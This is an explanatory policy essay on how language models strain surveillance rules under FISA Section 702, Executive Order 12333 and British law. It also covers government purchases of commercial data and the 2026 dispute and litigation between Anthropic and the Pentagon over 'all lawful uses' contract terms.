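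The FBI's searches are the fairest comparison with the 1970s. The bureau had supplied most of the American names for the NSA's MINARET watch list of dissidents, and half a century later it was searching intercepted communications for people involved in protests. The rules did not prevent this, but unlike MINARET, which ran for years without any judge knowing, the FBI's searches left records that Justice Department reviewers could examine and report to the court. The reviewers could do this because FBI staff had entered each name or other identifier as a search term.

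## How language models strain those rules

The older rules took effect when a person opened a message, chose a search term or asked for a name. A language model can interpret a message before anyone does any of these things. Some people think this does no harm because they do not believe a machine can invade privacy.

### The argument that machine reading is harmless

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made the case in The Washington Post in December 2005, days after the press revealed the warrantless interception that President Bush had authorised. Posner's argument runs roughly as follows:

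1. To invade your privacy, somebody has to learn something about you.
2. A computer that sorts messages learns nothing, because "a computer is not a sentient being".
3. So the sorting invades nobody's privacy.

Posner added that sorting protects privacy, since it keeps most messages away from intelligence officers.

This fitted the filters of 2005 fairly well. American law treats drug-sniffing dogs similarly. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a trained dog's sniff of a suitcase is not a search, largely because the sniff reveals only whether it contains drugs. A keyword filter also either gives an alert or doesn't.

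Critics attacked both premises. Against the first, they pointed out that people write differently if they know a machine scans their letters, and that a computer can put someone on a watch list before any official has read a word. Schneier answered the second in 2014, arguing that people don't mind undressing in front of a dog because it won't remember or tell anyone, whereas a computer stores what it scans and a person can look later. A defender of Posner could reply that the invasion begins when the person looks, and that the law should regulate the looking, as American rules largely did.

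A language model weakens the argument whether or not it has a mind, because it changes what reaches the official. Suppose a model reads the complaint about the well and files the note "angry at governor over missing well money". An official who reads the note knows what the sender said, so by Posner's first premise the official has invaded the sender's privacy, even if nobody opens the message. Orin Kerr, a law professor, also argued in 2005 that a computer search happens only when a human observes something, but he counted observing information about the data as well as the data itself, and a summary is clearly such information.

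An inference goes further, since the official may learn the sender's religion from messages that never mention it.

A model's recommendations are the hardest case for Posner. The official might see only a name and the words "refuse passport", and so learn almost nothing about the sender. On Posner's view the sender's privacy is intact, yet the sender has been refused a passport over a private remark. One could call this an injury to free speech rather than to privacy. Either way, a rule that applies only when an official reads the message would not prevent it.

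The argument still holds when a model reads a message, classifies it as uninteresting and deletes it without keeping a note, an index entry or any other record. German law makes a similar exception for messages that equipment discards at once. But an agency has little reason to discard the model's notes, which take up less space than the messages and are easier to search.

### Retention, masking and queries

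In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that has long criticised warrantless surveillance, went through the American rules one at a time and analysed how language models could affect them. Congress has not addressed the use of AI under Section 702, and if the surveillance court has done so, its reasoning is classified.

**Retention.** The five-year limit on keeping unreviewed information about Americans doesn't apply to material that a senior official states in writing serves a foreign intelligence purpose. The shortage of analysts used to limit how much anyone could justify keeping, but a model can draft justifications in bulk. Suppose ten million messages are about to expire and the model finds a reason to keep 2% of them. Spending one minute on each of the 200,000 justifications would take the official over 3,300 hours,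 or more than a year and a half of full-time work, so the official will probably sign them in batches. Patel also expects analysts to mark more material as potentially useful, in the hope that a model will later find a connection they missed.

The same model could also identify messages to delete, such as family news and medical appointments, in the first week, long before the five years are up. But the agency would have to instruct it to do so, and an agency risks more by deleting a useful message than by keeping a useless one.

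**Masking.** Intelligence reports usually replace a masked American's name with a label such as "USP1", and asking for the name leaves a record. But if one report describes USP1 as a baker in Dayton and another mentions that USP1 flew to Lahore in May, a model with access to other records may identify the person without anyone asking for the name. There is then no request to log, though the identification can still influence whom the FBI looks at next.

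A knowledgeable reader could always work out who a masked name such as "USP1" referred to in a few reports. A model can do this for all of them, and can also identify people from their writing. But an agency could also ask a model to identify USP1 in every draft report. If the model succeeds, the report contains too much detail. This would be a better test of masking than agencies had before, although a later reader with different records might still identify the person.

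The querying rules for Section 702 data rely on someone typing an American's name or other identifier, which leaves a record for auditors. A model can find the same person from a description, and it can write its own follow-up searches.

Language model queries affect the official statistics as well as the audits. The FBI's reported searches for Americans kept falling, to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If an FBI agent asked a model which people in Ohio had discussed arms exports with foreign targets, the answer might name 200 Americans, but a system that counts the identifiers searched would record no searches for Americans.

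Conventional software can cause similar problems. The Brennan Center, commenting on a newly released surveillance court opinion, argued that abuses through some of the FBI's querying tools were probably going undetected.

All three problems are worse under Executive Order 12333, where the executive branch writes and supervises the rules itself. Patel notes that the FBI has no specific rules for querying Americans' data collected under that order, only a general requirement that queries have a valid purpose.

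### Could software enforce the rules?

The simplest way to keep queries auditable is to log the prompts. An auditor can learn more from a prompt than from an identifier: "Jane Smith" gives no reason for the search, whereas "who is organising Saturday's protest?" largely does. But someone has to notice the prompt, and an agent may turn it into hundreds of searches, so the log would need to include those searches and their results. Reviewing it would probably require another model.

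A rule could also depend on what the model's answer contains. If the law treated any answer that identifies an American as a search for that American, the agent asking about Ohio would need 200 approvals, or would receive 200 masked names. The software would then have to recognise Americans reliably, which isn't always possible from an email address and a few messages.

Models might also apply minimisation better than people. A model can recognise that a caller is asking for legal advice even if the lawyer's number isn't on any list, and withhold the call before an analyst hears it. The model has to read the privileged conversation to do this, which seems reasonable if it then deletes the call and keeps no summary.

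The NSA designed protections of this kind long before language models. In the late 1990s a small team that included the mathematician William Binney developed ThinThread, a system for analysing who was in contact with whom. It was meant to encrypt Americans' identifiers, so that an analyst could trace a chain of contacts through an American's phone without seeing the number. Decrypting the number would require legal authority, and the system would track what analysts did. The NSA chose a bigger programme, Trailblazer, which failed. The Baltimore Sun reported in 2006 that the agency had kept part of ThinThread's analysis and dropped the privacy protections. ThinThread never ran at full scale, so its developers' claims are hard to test.

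The NSA also faced a legal objection, according to a draft report by its inspector general that Snowden leaked. In 1999 the agency proposed to chain through masked American numbers, and Justice Department lawyers told it that this would still be electronic surveillance under the 1978 Act. The lawyers evidently did not share Posner's view that sorting by machine is harmless.

In a 2015 study, the National Research Council found no software that could fully replace bulk collection, but thought automatic controls on the use of the collected data could help protect privacy. An agency would isolate the data so that analysts could reach it only through approved software, restrict the queries that software accepted, and audit the queries it ran.

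Isolation and auditing work much the same way with a language model, but restricting queries is harder. Software can easily check whether a phone number is on the list of approved seeds and stop the search after two hops, but it can't easily tell whether "people who may be helping a foreign government" is a proper query or a way of finding critics who happen to have relatives abroad. A second model could judge the query, but it would sometimes be wrong.

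These controls don't restrain an agency that can switch them off. Patel wants Congress to make agencies disclose how their models perform and how they affect Americans, and show that the limits on retention, masking and queries still work when the models are used.

### Data the government buys

Agencies can also avoid many of the interception rules by buying data. Phone apps and websites collect people's locations and browsing habits, and data brokers combine these records and sell them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) gave examples in the brief filed with ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026):

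- The Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years by January 2021. Staff needed only internal approval to search it.
- A company called X-Mode paid app developers to include its tracking code, then sold the data to American military customers. One of the apps was for Muslim prayer.
- The NSA and other parts of the Pentagon bought records of internet traffic that can reveal which websites people visit.

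In March 2026 the FBI's director confirmed to Congress that the bureau also buys such data, including location histories, according to *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*.

The government has several legal arguments for buying data from brokers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what agencies may demand from phone and internet companies, and data brokers are neither. The Pentagon maintains that buying data also falls outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and its manual counts anything the public can buy as "publicly available". In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to obtain seven days of someone's location records from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency reads *Carpenter* narrowly, as not covering purchases, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has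 suggested that a seller may consent to the sale on its own.

The ACLU and CDT add that an agency can buy a worldwide dataset and say it did not "intentionally" collect information about the Americans in it.

The government can buy records of the movements of millions of Americans without considering this mass domestic surveillance, because in its view nobody has searched or intercepted anything or singled out an American. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If "mass surveillance" means only the illegal kind, his statement does not cover purchases that the department considers lawful.

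Bought location data often comes without names. The owner of a phone can still be identified from where it is at night and during the workday, but this used to take an investigator some time. A database can find the home and office addresses, and a language model can compare them with staff lists, social media posts and browsing records, then write up the result. The ACLU and CDT expect agencies to do this on a large scale. Their evidence that agencies buy the data is much stronger than their evidence that any agency has yet used a language model in this way.

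### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, centred on the phrase "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

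These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, so part of a system for auditing prompts already existed, but Anthropic could not see the scores either.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every AI contract include similar "any lawful use" wording. At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

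Anthropic argued that AI makes it possible to surveil Americans in ways that existing law was not written for. It also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, and that it was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. The department answered that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception.

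The department had a point about who should decide, since a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for a statute. The company can change them, and nobody elected its executives. But when Congress has passed no law on the subject, limiting use to what is "lawful" rules out very little. In secret programmes, the executive branch's own lawyers also decide much of what counts as lawful.

It is unclear how much surveillance was at stake. EPIC's *Government AI is coming for your data* cites a New York Times report that the government wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. But *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the limits in American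 law. Anthropic's refusal was also limited. ACLU and CDT cite reporting that the company did not object to Claude being used on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which may include Americans' messages collected under Section 702. The refusal also did not protect foreigners, a gap that Tech Policy Press' *AI firms can limit military surveillance of Americans* criticises.

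On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing, the department had made two designations under different statutes.

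| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures as probably unlawful |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the separate designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the separate designation |

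In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond. In August Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and that Hegseth's designation was arbitrary and exceeded the statute. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic about the contract a day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here." The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. The next day, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

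By contrast, the appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the department's decision, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the second statute.

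These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier. They do not settle whether the government may use a language model to examine data about millions of Americans.

Other companies accepted the department's wording. On the day Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement that permitted use of its models for all lawful purposes. After criticism, OpenAI said it had added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. That clause covers some of what Anthropic wanted, but its effect depends largely on the word "intentionally", which agencies have interpreted in their own favor before. In May the Pentagon made deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use" (Patel 2026, *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*).

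### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that, under the transition rules, an order issued before the lapse stays in force until it expires. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the programme can run until 17 March 2027. The programme's existing limits on targeting, minimisation and querying also stay in force.

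American companies could challenge the government's demands, but they have little reason to. They remain protected from lawsuits if they comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they don't.

If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target it wants to monitor with help from American companies. Many of the nearly 350,000 existing targets would probably not meet that standard. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". Surveillance under such an order would have even less outside supervision than it had under Section 702.

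The administration and senior members of both parties want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives in January 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director warned Congress that delay would endanger lives. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

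*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, support an early renewal, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes one without major reforms. More than 25 civil society groups also object to using the defence bill for the renewal, and want agencies to obtain a warrant or other court order before searching for Americans' private communications.

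Supporters of the programme reply that the law has never required a warrant for these searches. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares calling them "warrantless" to complaining about an unlicensed microwave oven.

How well a warrant rule covers searches made through a language model will depend heavily on its wording. The Congressional Research Service describes one option, requiring a warrant for searches that use "U.S. person terms". That would have stopped many of the FBI's past abuses, in which staff typed in the names of protesters and donors. But an agent who asks a model to describe the organisers of a protest has not used such a term, so the rule might not apply. A rule that covered retrieving Americans' communications by any method would be harder to avoid.

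### Britain

British law has a similar gap. Its safeguards on bulk interception apply when staff select material for examination, and it is unclear whether a model that reads and summarises a message has "examined" it.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The campaign group relied on leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks, so the report is better evidence of the agencies' ambitions than of their daily practice. Some of its evidence is solid, such as the £330 million over four years that the government allotted in 2025 to a fund that invests in national security technology.

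Privacy International's main complaint is that the government is reluctant to regulate AI and exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules it does make. For example, the Data Protection Act 2018 generally bars the agencies from relying on automated processing alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone, but they can claim an exemption where national security requires it.

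The government says the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies whatever software the agencies use. A minister and a judge must still approve bulk warrants, every use of the power must be necessary and proportionate, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the agencies. The government has also argued that some of the rules were too strict. The agencies told Anderson, who reviewed the Act in 2023, that its safeguards for large personal datasets made it harder to train machine-learning systems, even on public material. In 2024, Parliament relaxed those safeguards for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy.

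Checking whether an agency acted proportionately depends on the technology it used, although the government is right that the duty itself does not. When an analyst searches intercepted messages, the commissioner's inspectors can read the reason the analyst recorded. To check a model that has read a million messages and picked out 50, the inspectors would need its instructions, its notes and a sample of the messages it did not pick. Nobody outside the agencies and their inspectors can tell whether such records exist.
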